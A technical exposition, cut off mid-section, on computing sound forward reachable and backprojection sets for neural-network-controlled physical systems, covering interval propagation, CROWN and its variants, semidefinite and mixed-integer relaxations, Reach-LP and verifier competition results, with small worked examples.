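# Computationally efficient bounds on the reachable and backprojection sets of neural feedback loops

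## Neural feedback loops and the sets to be bounded

A neural feedback loop is a physical system controlled by a neural network, which takes the system's current state at each time step and outputs a control input. The state might be the position and speed of a small robot, and the control input the acceleration its motors should produce. Such networks have made legged robots walk over rough ground and helped drones recover from violent manoeuvres, jobs that remain hard for classical controllers. However, the usual ways of training them don't guarantee that the robot will avoid collisions. Engineers can run the system from thousands of starting states and look for collisions, but this leaves the states between the samples unchecked. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) note in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* that industry relies on such sampling because it scales,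 but that it cannot provide a formal guarantee.

Reachability analysis starts from a whole set of states and computes a set that is certain to contain every state that can follow, or every state that could have come before. The exact sets can be computed only for small problems, so practical methods compute simpler sets that provably contain the exact ones or provably lie inside them. It is hard to do this quickly and still get sets accurate enough to be useful in a proof.

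### The closed loop

Time runs in discrete steps. Write x(t) for the state, a vector of n numbers, and u(t) for the control input. The plant, meaning the system without its controller, is a function p that gives the next state, and the network is a function π that gives the control input. Putting one into the other yields the closed loop f:

x(t+1) = p(x(t), π(x(t))) = f(x(t)).

Much of the work on fast bounds concerns linear plants, where p(x, u) = Ax + Bu + c with known matrices A and B and a known vector c. The loop as a whole is still nonlinear, because π is. A feedforward network with M hidden layers computes its output layer by layer:

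z₀ = x, zₘ₊₁ = σ(Wₘzₘ + bₘ), π(x) = W_M z_M + b_M.

Each W is a weight matrix, each b is a bias vector, and σ is the activation function, which acts on each entry separately. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), σ(z) = max(0, z).

A neural feedback loop small enough to work by hand has one state variable x, with the plant x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) and the one-neuron controller u(t) = −0.5·max(0, x(t)). A positive state halves at every step, while a negative state does not change.

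### Forward and backward sets

The forward reachable set Rₜ contains every state the loop can occupy at time t when it starts in an initial set X₀. Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021) define it recursively in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, where R₀ = X₀ and Rₜ₊₁ is the image of Rₜ under f. In the one-neuron example, the interval [−1, 6] becomes [−1, 3] after one step and [−1, 1.5] after two.

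Backward analysis begins at the other end, with a target set X_T that may be an obstacle or a goal. The backprojection set holds the states from which the network's own control leads into the target:

P₋₁ = {x : f(x) ∈ X_T}.

Applying the same definition to P₋₁ gives P₋₂, and so on. Each set corresponds to an exact number of steps, so proving that the system avoids an obstacle for ten steps requires considering ten sets.

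A larger set ignores the network. The backreachable set holds every state from which some admissible control would lead into the target, whether or not the network would choose it:

R₋₁ = {x ∈ X : p(x, u) ∈ X_T for some u ∈ U}.

Here U is the set of controls that the hardware allows, and X is the operating region, the states that the system can plausibly occupy. If the network's outputs stay within U and the states lie in X, the backprojection set is a subset of the backreachable set. In the one-neuron example with target [2, 3] and controls in [−3, 3], the backreachable set is [−1, 6], while the backprojection set is only [4, 6], the states that halve into the target. The backreachable set is useful because, as *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) points out, it depends on the control limits and not on the network, so one can compute it first and then study the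 network on that region alone.

Forward reachable sets and backprojection sets can both be used to check whether a system avoids an obstacle, but *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Katz and colleagues, 2022) gives an example where only the backward analysis succeeds. A ground robot passes an obstacle on one side or the other depending on exactly where it starts. A single convex set that contains both bundles of trajectories also covers the obstacle between them, so the forward analysis raises a false alarm. The backprojection sets of the obstacle stay close to it and never touch the starting set, which shows that the robot avoids the obstacle.

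### On which side to err

Suppose that an analysis has bounded the network's output, so that for every state x in some region the control lies between a lower function πᴸ(x) and an upper function πᵁ(x). CROWN, an algorithm that passes linear bounds backward through a network's layers, supplies such functions. Rober and colleagues build two different sets from them. The over-approximation of the backprojection set contains x if *some* control between πᴸ(x) and πᵁ(x) leads into the target. The under-approximation contains x if *every* control between them does. The true control is one of those between the bounds, though nobody has computed which, and from this the containments follow:

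under-approximation ⊆ backprojection set ⊆ over-approximation.

Checking that the system avoids an obstacle requires the over-approximation. If the starting set does not intersect it, no control within the bounds, including the network's, leads from a starting state into the obstacle. An under-approximation cannot show this because it may omit states that do collide. Checking that the system reaches a goal requires the under-approximation, since a starting set inside it is certain to arrive, whereas membership in the over-approximation means only that arrival is possible.

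The one-neuron loop shows how much the approximations depend on the quality of the bounds. On [−1, 6] the control lies between −0.5x − 0.5 and 0, so the next state lies between 0.5x − 0.5 and x. With the target [2, 3], the over-approximation is [2, 6], twice as long as the true [4, 6]. The under-approximation is empty, because no state has its whole range of possible successors inside the target. Replacing the upper bound 0 with −0.5x, which is also valid, shrinks the over-approximation to [4, 6], which is exact, and expands the under-approximation to [5, 6]. Everett and colleagues saw the same effect in two dimensions, where loose bounds left many of their under-approximations empty.

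With the cruder bounds, the state 3.5 counts as dangerous because its successor could be anything from 1.25 to 3.5, and part of that range is in the target. Its actual successor is 1.75, so this is a false alarm. A sound bound holds for every state considered, not merely for sampled ones, so false alarms are the only errors it can cause. The proof may fail for a safe system, but it cannot succeed for an unsafe one. This guarantee applies to the model, so the proof does not guarantee safety if the true plant differs from p or if the system starts outside the operating region X.

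Akinwande and colleagues get the same two quantifiers from an unknown disturbance acting on the plant, which gives a state many successors even when the network's output is known exactly. They separate the states that *must* enter the target, because all their successors lie in it, from the states that *may* enter it, because at least one does. Proving that the system reaches the target requires an under-approximation of the "must" set, and proving that it avoids the target requires an over-approximation of the "may" set. Without a disturbance, both sets equal the backprojection set.

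Forward analysis is simpler in this respect because over-approximations can be used to verify both that the system reaches the goal and that it avoids obstacles. The test of Everett and colleagues requires that the last forward set lie inside the goal and that no forward set touch an obstacle. If the over-approximations meet these conditions, the true sets do too, because they lie inside the over-approximations.

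### Why nobody computes the sets exactly

A ReLU neuron is either active, passing its input on unchanged, or inactive, with output zero. For a fixed set of active neurons, the network is a single affine function on a polyhedron of inputs, which can be analyzed quickly with a linear program. The difficulty is that h hidden neurons can have up to 2ʰ combinations of active and inactive states, although *ReLU Neural Networks, Polyhedral Decompositions, and Persistent Homology* (2023) notes that far fewer occur.

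Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired an earlier proof that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network has an input that satisfies given linear constraints and produces an output that satisfies others. They also showed that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. Capping the number of neurons with piecewise-linear activations makes the problem solvable in polynomial time, so the difficulty comes from determining which neurons are active and which are inactive.

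That is one pass through the network, and in a feedback loop the combinations multiply from step to step. A controller with ten neurons has at most 1,024 patterns in one step, but up to 2⁵⁰, about 10¹⁵, over five. For a linear plant and a fixed number of steps, the exact forward set from a polyhedron is still a finite union of polyhedra, but there may be far too many of them to list. These counts are worst cases, and small networks can be handled exactly. In their method for nonlinear plants, Rober and colleagues use an exact encoding of a controller with three hidden layers of ten neurons as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a linear optimization problem in which some variables take only whole-number values.

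If the number of steps is unlimited, no algorithm can decide in general whether a neural feedback loop reaches a target. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) proves this even for a plant that only returns the network's output as the next state. The proof uses a network with three inputs and three outputs, which hold the line number and the two counters of a simple computing device called a two-counter machine. Each pass through the network carries out one instruction. The loop reaches the target exactly when the machine halts, which no algorithm can decide in general. *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks* (2021) proves that global asymptotic stability is also undecidable for a linear plant controlled by a ReLU network. The bounds discussed here all concern a horizon fixed in advance.

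Backward analysis is also difficult because the change of variables used to reverse ordinary systems does not work for a neural network. If the output of a ReLU is 0, its input may have been any number at or below 0, so a set passed backward through the network soon becomes unbounded. Everett and colleagues add that an invertible activation would not solve the problem, because weight matrices are generally not invertible. For example, a layer that turns five numbers into one loses information that cannot be recovered. Other researchers have designed invertible networks, or trained networks to be nearly invertible, but a method that depends on this excludes most existing controllers. Everett and colleagues therefore use the backreachable set, which gives a bounded region on which forward tools can bound the network.

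### Looseness and cost

Some of the gap between a computed set and the true one comes from relaxation, which replaces an exact constraint with a looser one that is easier to handle. Analysts usually relax the network when the plant is linear, but may relax the dynamics instead when it is nonlinear, as in the MILP method just mentioned. The shape of the stored set adds to the gap. Most fast methods store a box, which is a lower and an upper limit on each state variable, and a box fits a slanted or curved set badly. Rober and colleagues found that some error remained even after they cut the region into a 100 × 100 grid, because points could pass through the corners of the intermediate boxes without passing through the true sets. Looseness also accumulates over time steps, since each step starts from a set that is already too large. Rober (2025), in *Practical Techniques for Reachability-Based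 Safety Verification of Real-World Neural Feedback Loops*, identifies this wrapping effect as the reason over-approximations that take little computation become useless over long horizons.

Time can buy back some of each. To a first approximation the price is a product:

cost = time steps × cells × bounds per cell × cost of one bound.

A method can split a set into pieces, called cells, and bound each one separately and more tightly. Rober and colleagues count 2·n·r·τ linear programs for their linear method, because it computes a lower and an upper limit for each of n state variables in each of r cells at each of τ steps. With two state variables, one cell and five steps, that makes 20. Their quadrotor model has six state variables, and the safety proof succeeded only when a uniform grid divided each of them into five. That gives 5⁶ = 15,625 cells and 187,500 linear programs for every time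 step. The factors depend on each other. For instance, a method that treats several steps jointly accumulates less looseness, but each of its bounds takes more computation.

### The double integrator and the error measure

Many of the early methods share one test case, the double integrator. It describes an object moving along a line, with its position and velocity as the state and its acceleration as the control input:

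A = [1 1; 0 1], B = [0.5; 1], c = 0, with a time step of one second.

Everett and colleagues took the plant from earlier work on Reach-SDP, a method based on semidefinite programs (linear optimization over positive semidefinite matrices). To build the controller, they started with model predictive control, a conventional scheme that, at every step, plans ahead (here, ten steps) and applies the first move of the plan. They recorded 2,420 pairs of states and controls from this scheme and trained a ReLU network to imitate them. The network has two hidden layers of five neurons each, with 51 weights and biases in total. Rober and colleagues reused the same controller for backward analysis, and Rober still reported results on a double integrator in 2025, along with results on a ground robot and a quadrotor.

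To compare methods, both groups measure how much too large a set is:

error = (area of the computed set) / (area of the smallest box around sampled true states) − 1.

An error of 0 means the box is as small as possible, and an error of 1 means it has twice the necessary area. On the double integrator, Everett and colleagues found errors from 12 to 654,556 across six methods. Part of that spread arises because the error is relative to the necessary area. The controller steers the object toward the origin, so the true set shrinks and the same excess width produces a larger error.

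The measure has two weaknesses. First, its reference box comes from simulation, and samples can miss reachable states, which makes the box too small and the reported error, if anything, too high. Second, because the reference is itself a box, the measure ignores the misfit between a box and the true shape, which makes the methods look more accurate than they are. For example, if the double integrator starts in the square where position and velocity both range from 0 to 1 and runs for one step without control, the reachable set is a parallelogram of area 1, and the smallest box around it has area 2. A method that returned this box would have a reported error of 0.

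Splitting also takes less computation on the double integrator than on larger systems because it has only two state variables. Dividing each variable's range into five pieces gives 25 cells, compared with 15,625 for the quadrotor. A method that needs fine splitting to be accurate will therefore rank higher on the double integrator than it would on a larger system.

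## Bounding the output of the neural network controller

Most fast reachability methods repeat one calculation many times: given a region of states, usually a box, they find limits that the network's output respects everywhere in it. The techniques range from a handful of multiplications to an exact search whose time can grow exponentially. Two networks small enough to work by hand make the differences visible. One is the one-neuron controller u = −0.5·max(0, x), here on the region [−1, 2]. Its controls run from −1 to 0, and the next states x + u run from −1 to 1. The other network has two inputs and two neurons,

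π(x) = max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, x₁ − x₂),

and both inputs range from −1 to 1. Its largest output on this square is 2.

### Interval propagation

The technique that needs the least computation passes a lower and an upper limit for every neuron forward through the network. At a weight matrix, the upper limit of each sum combines the upper limits of inputs with positive weights and the lower limits of inputs with negative weights. At a ReLU, max(0, ·) is applied to both limits, which remain valid because the function never decreases. This takes about as much computation as running the network twice, so it grows as mn² for m layers of n neurons.

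Interval propagation produces a box of controls that has no connection to the state. In the two-neuron network, each neuron's input ranges from −2 to 2, so each can output up to 2, and interval propagation bounds the sum by 4. But the sum never reaches 4, because max(0, x₁ + x₂) equals 2 only when x₂ = 1, and max(0, x₁ − x₂) only when x₂ = −1.

The one-neuron controller has the same problem one step later. Interval propagation gives its exact control range, [−1, 0], but adding this range to the states [−1, 2] gives next states in [−2, 2], twice the true width. The lower bound of −2 comes from adding the control −1 to the state −1, but the controller outputs −1 only at the state 2. Everett and colleagues note that some earlier reachability methods did roughly this, and call the result excessively conservative because a controller would not apply both of its extremes at every state.

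### Two lines around a ReLU

Affine bounds preserve the control's dependence on the state by bounding the control with functions of the state instead of constants. Their construction starts from a single neuron whose input y lies in [l, h]. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is always active, and if h ≤ 0, it is always inactive. In both cases the neuron is stable and needs no approximation because it is already linear on the interval. An unstable neuron, with l < 0 < h, has a kink inside the interval, so two lines must enclose it.

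Any line above the ReLU has to be at least 0 at y = l and at least h at y = h. The lowest line that manages both is the chord through the points (l, 0) and (h, h):

max(0, y) ≤ h(y − l)/(h − l).

The chord is an upper bound because the ReLU is convex and so never rises above the chord between the endpoints of the interval. No other linear upper bound lies below this chord anywhere on the interval.

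The lower line can be a·y for any slope a from 0 to 1. If y is positive, a·y is at most y, and if y is negative, a·y is at most 0, so the line never exceeds the ReLU. No single slope is best, because slope 0 is exact for negative inputs and slope 1 is exact for positive ones.

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, the paper that introduced CROWN, choose the slope that minimizes the area between the lower line and the ReLU. That area is

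a·l²/2 + (1 − a)·h²/2,

which is linear in a, so the minimum lies at one end: a = 1 if h ≥ |l|, and a = 0 otherwise. An earlier algorithm, Fast-Lin, had given both lines the slope h/(h − l). Zhang and colleagues compared the two on image classifiers with 1,024 neurons per layer, measuring how large a change to the image provably leaves the classification the same. The adaptive slopes raised this certified size by 19% to 26%, and the computation took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long.

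The construction extends to smooth activation functions such as tanh and the sigmoid, using chords and tangents as the two lines. A binary search finds the point of tangency when the input range includes 0. Zhang and colleagues report that the extra time is about 20%.

### Passing the lines back through the layers

To get an upper bound on one output of the network, CROWN begins at the output and works toward the state. The output is a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer. CROWN replaces each neuron with its upper line if its weight is positive and with its lower line if its weight is negative. The result is a linear function of the inputs to that layer, and those inputs are themselves weighted sums of the neurons one layer back. Multiplying out gives new weights, and the replacement starts again. After the earliest layer only the state remains. A second pass with the roles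 of the lines exchanged yields the lower bound, so that for every x in the region

Φx + β ≤ π(x) ≤ Ψx + α,

where Φ and Ψ are matrices and α and β are vectors.

For the one-neuron controller on [−1, 2], l = −1 and h = 2, so

a·x ≤ max(0, x) ≤ (2/3)(x + 1).

The output weight −0.5 is negative, which exchanges the lines:

−(x + 1)/3 ≤ u ≤ −0.5·a·x.

In the notation above, Φ = β = −1/3, Ψ = −0.5a and α = 0. After adding x, the next state lies between (2x − 1)/3 and (1 − 0.5a)x. Since h is larger than |l|, the area rule sets a = 1, so the next state lies in [−1, 1]. This is the exact range, whereas interval propagation gave [−2, 2].

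When the region is a box, computing constant limits from the affine bounds doesn't require an optimization solver. If the box has center c and half-widths r, the largest value of Ψx + α is Ψc + |Ψ|r + α, where |Ψ| is the elementwise absolute value of Ψ.

The lines need limits l and h for every hidden neuron, and CROWN gets these by running the same backward pass from each hidden layer in turn. A pass that starts at layer k multiplies about k matrices of size n × n, each multiplication taking on the order of n³ operations. Over all m layers this adds up to O(m²n³). For the double integrator's controller, with two hidden layers of five neurons and an output layer, m²n³ is at most 1,125, so computing a bound takes almost no time on a modern processor. Zhang and colleagues certified a network with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. With a small controller, then,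 the computation time depends mainly on how many bounds an analysis requires.

CROWN is exact when every neuron is stable. Otherwise, the gaps between the unstable neurons and their bounding lines carry over into its bounds. In the two-neuron network, both chords have the form (y + 2)/2 and sum to x₁ + 2. The x₂ terms cancel, which lowers the upper bound from the interval bound of 4 to 3. This still exceeds the true maximum of 2 because each neuron has its own pair of lines, so the relaxation allows both neurons to reach their upper lines at the same state.

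### Why larger regions give looser bounds

The gap between the chord and the ReLU is largest at y = 0, where it is h|l|/(h + |l|). The area between them is h|l|/2. On [−1, 2], the largest gap is 2/3. Doubling both endpoints to get [−2, 4] doubles this gap to 4/3 and quadruples the area.

A larger region also makes more neurons unstable. If x₁ ranges from 0.5 to 1 and x₂ from −0.5 to 0.5, both neurons of the two-neuron network are active throughout, and CROWN returns 2x₁, which is exact. Both neurons are unstable on the full square. The effect compounds in deeper networks because loose limits in one layer widen the input intervals of the next.

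Everett and colleagues name this looseness as a main obstacle to analyzing large initial sets. The feedback loop makes it worse, because each step relaxes the network over the loose set from the previous step.

Cutting the region into cells reverses the process. Halving [−1, 2] leaves no kink, and so no gap, on the right half [0.5, 2], and reduces the gap on the left half [−1, 0.5] from 2/3 to 1/3. The benefit comes mostly from cells that avoid the kink. A cell that keeps the kink in the same relative position, such as [−0.5, 1], has half the gap but also half the length, so the ratio of gap to length is unchanged.

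### Optimized slopes

Another option is to use more computation on a single region. The area rule picks each slope without regard to what the bound is for, which can make the bound loose, as the one-neuron controller shows. For the control, a = 0 gives the exact range [−1, 0], while a = 1 gives [−1, 0.5]. For the next state, a = 1 gives the exact range [−1, 1], while a = 0 gives [−1, 2].

α-CROWN therefore treats the slopes of the unstable neurons as variables and adjusts them by gradient ascent to tighten the particular bound in question. (The α in the name refers to these slopes and not to the intercept α above.) Every slope from 0 to 1 is valid, so the user can stop after any number of iterations and still have a sound bound. The price is roughly another trip through the network and back for each iteration. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of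 Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, reproduce a description by the developers, who optimize the bounds of the hidden layers together with those of the output.

The chord's slope, however, is fixed. In the two-neuron network, both output weights are positive, so the upper bound uses only chords, and α-CROWN gives the same upper bound as CROWN, 3.

### Branching on neurons

A verifier can close the gap under a chord with branch and bound, which splits an unstable neuron into the cases y ≥ 0 and y ≤ 0. The neuron is linear in each case. The verifier bounds both cases, keeps the worse bound, and continues splitting until the bound is tight enough or no unstable neurons remain. If none remain, the bound is exact.

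After the split, the bound for each case still covers states that belong to the other case. In the active case of the one-neuron controller, u = −0.5x. Its largest value over the box [−1, 2] is 0.5, at x = −1, which is outside the active case. β-CROWN corrects this with a multiplier μ ≥ 0 (the β in its name). Since x ≥ 0 in the active case, −0.5x + μx is a valid upper bound on u for any such μ, and μ = 0.5 gives the exact bound, 0. Because the multipliers fit into the backward pass, the method needs no linear program for each case and runs well on graphics processors.

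Branching can require several splits before the overall bound improves. Suppose we split the neuron max(0, x₁ + x₂) of the two-neuron network. The bound drops to 2 in the inactive case but stays at 3 in the active case, at the corner x₁ = x₂ = 1. The overall bound falls to 2 only after we also split the other neuron in the active case. Three cases suffice here, but k unstable neurons can produce up to 2ᵏ cases.

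Branching also differs in its output, which is a bound on one chosen quantity or a yes-or-no answer to one question. It does not supply one pair of affine functions for the whole region, because each case has its own. To bound the next state of a linear plant, one can append the plant to the network as a further linear layer and bound that layer's output.

The developers of α,β-CROWN, a verifier that combines both techniques, have since added ways to reduce the number of cases. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) includes the team's description of one of these, Clip-and-Verify, which removes parts of the search region already proved safe and tightens the hidden layers' bounds on the rest. The team reports that it more than halved the time needed to verify neural Lyapunov functions, energy-like functions used to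 prove that a controlled system is stable.

### Semidefinite relaxation

Instead of enumerating cases, semidefinite methods describe the ReLU with quadratic constraints. The equation z = max(0, y) holds exactly when

z ≥ 0, z ≥ y, and z² = zy,

since the last condition says that either z or z − y is zero. Now collect the number 1, the states and all the neuron outputs in a vector v. The matrix vvᵀ contains every product of two of these quantities, so each quadratic constraint becomes a linear constraint on the matrix entries. The hard part is the requirement that the matrix really has the form vvᵀ. Dropping it, and asking only that the matrix be positive semidefinite, leaves a semidefinite program (SDP). Reach-SDP, the method that Hu and colleagues published in 2020, joins constraints of this kind to the plant's equation and so bounds the next state directly.

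The products link neurons that CROWN treats separately. In the two-neuron network, call the neuron outputs z₁ and z₂, and let s = z₁ + z₂ and d = z₁ − z₂. Adding the two quadratic constraints gives

(s² + d²)/2 = x₁s + x₂d ≤ |s| + |d|,

because neither input exceeds 1 in size. Since s ≥ 0, it follows that s²/2 − s ≤ |d| − d²/2 ≤ 1/2, and hence s ≤ 1 + √2, or about 2.41. The same steps work inside the SDP, so its bound on the output is at least this good, compared with 3 from CROWN.

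The matrix has a row for each neuron, so the number of unknowns grows with the square of the number of neurons, and solver time grows even faster. Zhang and colleagues describe one earlier semidefinite method as limited to networks with a single hidden layer. Everett and colleagues used linear bounds, which are faster to compute but looser than Reach-SDP's.

### Exact mixed-integer encoding

A MILP represents each unstable neuron with a variable δ that is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it is inactive:

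z ≥ 0, z ≥ y, z ≤ hδ, z ≤ y − l(1 − δ), δ ∈ {0, 1}.

Setting δ = 1 forces z = y, and setting δ = 0 forces z = 0. The solver then finds the true maximum of any linear function of the output, up to its numerical tolerance. For the two-neuron network, this maximum is 2.

If δ may take any value between 0 and 1, the two upper bounds on z together give the chord bound z ≤ h(y − l)/(h − l). The solver's initial linear program therefore has the same gap as the ReLU relaxation. Tighter bounds l and h shrink this gap and identify stable neurons, which need no δ. α,β-CROWN therefore first runs α-CROWN to compute l and h and then, on smaller networks, passes the problem to a mixed-integer solver using the formulation of Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake.

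The search can take exponential time in the number of unstable neurons. Even solving a linear program for every neuron took orders of magnitude longer than CROWN when Zhang and colleagues tried it on their small test networks. The encoding also requires piecewise-linear activation functions. In the work of Rober and colleagues, the mixed-integer method for nonlinear plants works only with ReLU and similar functions, while the linear method also works with tanh and the sigmoid because CROWN can bound them.

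### Network verifiers in 2025 and 2026

In 2018, Zhang and colleagues wrote that Reluplex, an exact solver, could take several hours to answer one question about a network with 300 neurons, five inputs and five outputs. Networks of this size, from the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, are now a standard test in VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for network verifiers. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues limited verifiers to 116 seconds per question on these networks.

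α,β-CROWN won in 2025 and again in 2026, when it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. Both years' organizers conclude that the best tools run linear bound propagation with branch and bound on graphics processors. The 2026 results also give a rough idea of what each ingredient contributes. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, applies CROWN and then α-CROWN without any branching. It proved 544 properties, against 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. Agate, which used interval propagation and split the inputs, proved 254. These numbers exaggerate the differences between the techniques, since both tools entered fewer benchmarks than the winner, SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor, and Agate was an unfinished program.

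The benchmarks range from image classifiers with thousands of inputs to malware detectors and models of power grids, and a few resemble neural feedback loops:

| Benchmark | Inputs | Parameters | What the verifier must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinearizeNN | 4 | 203,000 | An aircraft-taxiing controller stays between two affine functions of its input |
| LSNC-ReLU | 6 | 275 | A controller stabilizes a model of a quadrotor |
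| cersyve | 2 to 6 | 1,000 to 4,000 | A safety certificate holds for every state in a bounded region |

CROWN computes affine bounds on the network's output, Φx + β and Ψx + α, whereas in LinearizeNN the affine functions are given and the verifier only checks that they are bounds. One could therefore guess a tighter pair than CROWN's and use a verifier to confirm it. LSNC-ReLU and cersyve build the plant into the network, so a verifier can check a property of the closed loop on a single pass. With so few inputs, splitting the region of states can also work better than splitting the neurons. PyRAT, another entrant, splits the input region on small problems and the neurons in larger ReLU networks.

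The double integrator's 51-parameter controller is smaller than any of these, so a verifier should be able to answer a single query about it exactly. But reachability analysis requires far more queries than the competition does. If each of the 187,500 linear programs in the quadrotor analysis took one second, each time step would take 52 hours. A full verifier could replace CROWN here only if its tighter bounds allowed far fewer cells. It seems better suited to resolving the few cases that fast bounds leave undecided.

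A proof also depends on the correctness of the program that produces it. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 results from NeuralSAT, the fourth-placed tool, and one from α,β-CROWN that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Rounding can also affect the result, and in 2025 the organizers found inputs that violated a property on one machine and satisfied it on another. If a controller's computed bounds clear an obstacle by less than the rounding error, the controller has not been proved safe, however tight the bounds are.

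## Forward reachable sets from linear bounds

A forward analysis repeatedly takes a box of states at time t and computes a box that is certain to contain every state reachable from it at time t + 1. CROWN bounds the control over the first box, but the next state also depends on the current state, and the accuracy of the result depends heavily on how the analysis combines the control bounds with the current state.

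### Separate analysis

To describe the next set, pick a direction d, written as a row vector, and look for the largest value of d·x(t+1). With two state variables, d = (1, 0) gives the upper limit of the first variable, and d = (−1, 0) gives its lower limit with the sign reversed. A box with n state variables needs 2n such directions, and other directions give slanted facets. For a linear plant,

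d·x(t+1) = dAx + dBu + dc.

The easiest method to program analyzes the network and the plant separately. It first computes the range of controls the network can output for states in the box. Then it maximizes dAx over the states and dBu over the controls, and adds the two maxima. The sum is a sound bound, but the system attains it only if the state that maximizes dAx also receives the control that maximizes dBu. With most controllers, the two terms partly cancel instead, because a controller that steers the system toward the origin pushes hardest against the states farthest from it. Separate analysis misses this cancellation because it allows every state to receive the most extreme control.

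In the one-neuron example, a single step of this kind from [−1, 2] gave [−2, 2], twice the true width. The error grows with each step. The new box still contains the state 2, where the controller outputs −1, so the lower limit falls by 1 at each of the next two steps, to −3 and then −4, while the true set shrinks. The control range of −1 to 0 is already exact, so a better bound on the network would not help.

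### The joint bound of Reach-LP

Everett, Habibi and How (2021), in *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, introduced a method called Reach-LP that keeps the control tied to the state. It starts from CROWN's affine bounds,

Φx + β ≤ π(x) ≤ Ψx + α,

and puts them into the plant's equation before maximizing anything. The row vector dB has one entry for each control input, which tells how strongly that input pushes the next state in the direction d. If the entry is positive or zero, the worst case is the largest control, so Reach-LP uses the upper bound for that input. If the entry is negative, the worst case is the smallest control, and Reach-LP uses the lower bound.

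For the double integrator, B = [0.5; 1]. In the direction (1, 0), dB is 0.5, so the upper limit on position uses the upper bound on the acceleration. In the direction (1, −1), dB is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so Reach-LP uses the lower bound. With several inputs, the choice can differ between inputs for the same direction.

Collect the chosen rows of Ψ and Φ in a matrix Υ and the chosen entries of α and β in a vector Γ. Then every state x in the box satisfies

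d·x(t+1) ≤ Mx + q, where M = d(A + BΥ) and q = d(BΓ + c).

The control no longer appears, leaving one linear function of the state to maximize over the box. If the current set is a polytope, this is a linear program, hence the name. The lower limit is computed the same way, with the choice of bounds reversed and a minimum in place of the maximum.

Any smaller limit would be unsound for some controller that fits between the affine bounds. The remaining looseness in a single step therefore comes from CROWN and the shape of the stored set. The joint bound is never looser than the one from separate analysis with the same affine bounds, because the maximum of a sum is at most the sum of the maxima.

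Using the network itself instead of the affine bounds would make the limit exact, but the problem would no longer be linear. Hu, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020) say in *Reach-SDP* that an earlier mixed-integer method solves this problem but scales badly with the size of the network and with the volume and dimension of the initial set.

For the one-neuron example, where B = 1, the joint bound is the one already worked out from CROWN's lines: on [−1, 2] the next state lies between (2x − 1)/3 and (1 − 0.5a)x, where a is the slope of the line below the ReLU. Three steps from [−1, 2], with the chord rebuilt over each new box, give:

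| Step | True set | Separate | Joint, a = 0 | Joint, CROWN's area rule | Joint, a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [−1, 1] | [−2, 2] | [−1, 2] | [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] |
| 2 | [−1, 0.5] | [−3, 2] | [−1, 2] | [−1, 0.5] | [−1, 0.5] |
| 3 | [−1, 0.25] | [−4, 2] | [−1, 2] | [−1, 0.5] | [−1, 0.25] |

The area rule gives a = 1 for the first two steps. At the third step, the box [−1, 0.5] lies mostly on the negative side, so the rule switches to a = 0 and the upper limit stops falling. The rule does not depend on the plant. Still, even the worst joint column avoids the steady growth of separate analysis, because each state is paired with a control that the bounds allow at that state.

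### A formula in place of the solver

When the current set is a box, the maximum of Mx + q has the same closed form as the constant limits on the control. Let x̊ be the center of the box and ε its vector of half-widths. Each state is x̊ plus an offset, and the offset in variable k can take any value from −εₖ to εₖ regardless of the other variables. Its contribution to Mx is largest at the end of that range where the sign matches Mₖ, and there it equals |εₖMₖ|. Adding up the variables gives

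max (Mx + q) = Σₖ |εₖMₖ| + Mx̊ + q.

The formula for the minimum has a minus sign in front of the sum. In the one-neuron example with a = 1, the upper limit has M = 0.5, q = 0, x̊ = 0.5 and ε = 1.5, so the formula gives 0.75 + 0.25 = 1, as before.

Everett and colleagues added this formula in the journal version. They prove a slightly more general result, in which the set is a ball in another norm. For a Euclidean ball, the Euclidean length of the vector of products εₖMₖ replaces the sum of absolute values. A polytope with slanted facets still needs the solver.

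The formula and the linear program give identical sets, so the only effect is on the runtime:

| System | Cells | Linear programs (s) | Closed form (s) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator, 5 steps | 1 | 0.229 | 0.017 | 13× |
| Double integrator, 5 steps | 16 | 3.308 | 0.265 | 12× |
| Quadrotor, 6 state variables | 1 | 2.375 | 0.110 | 22× |
| Quadrotor, 6 state variables | 16 | 37.932 | 1.738 | 22× |

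Computing the double integrator's reachable sets over five steps takes 20 linear programs. Using the formula instead saves 0.212 seconds, or about a hundredth of a second per program. That is a long time for a problem with two variables, and much of it is probably overhead from cvxpy, the general-purpose modelling library that prepares each program for the solver. A leaner implementation might narrow the gap, but it could hardly be faster than a formula that takes a few multiplications.

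### Control limits and noise

Actuators have limits. If the network outputs an acceleration of 3 and the motors can deliver at most 1, the plant receives 1. The function that limits the control to between u_min and u_max is flat, then rising, then flat again. It is neither convex nor concave, so it doesn't fit directly into the linear program.

In the conference paper, Everett, Habibi and How applied only one of the two limits to each bound. They took the smaller of CROWN's upper bound and u_max as the upper bound on the control, and the larger of CROWN's lower bound and u_min as the lower bound. This fails if CROWN's upper bound drops below u_min at some state, because the actuator still delivers u_min, which exceeds that bound. Their program would raise an error in such cases, but none occurred in their experiments.

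The journal version borrows a better solution from Hu and colleagues, who write the cut-off as two extra ReLU layers at the end of the network:

v = max(0, π(x) − u_min) + u_min,
u = u_max − max(0, u_max − v).

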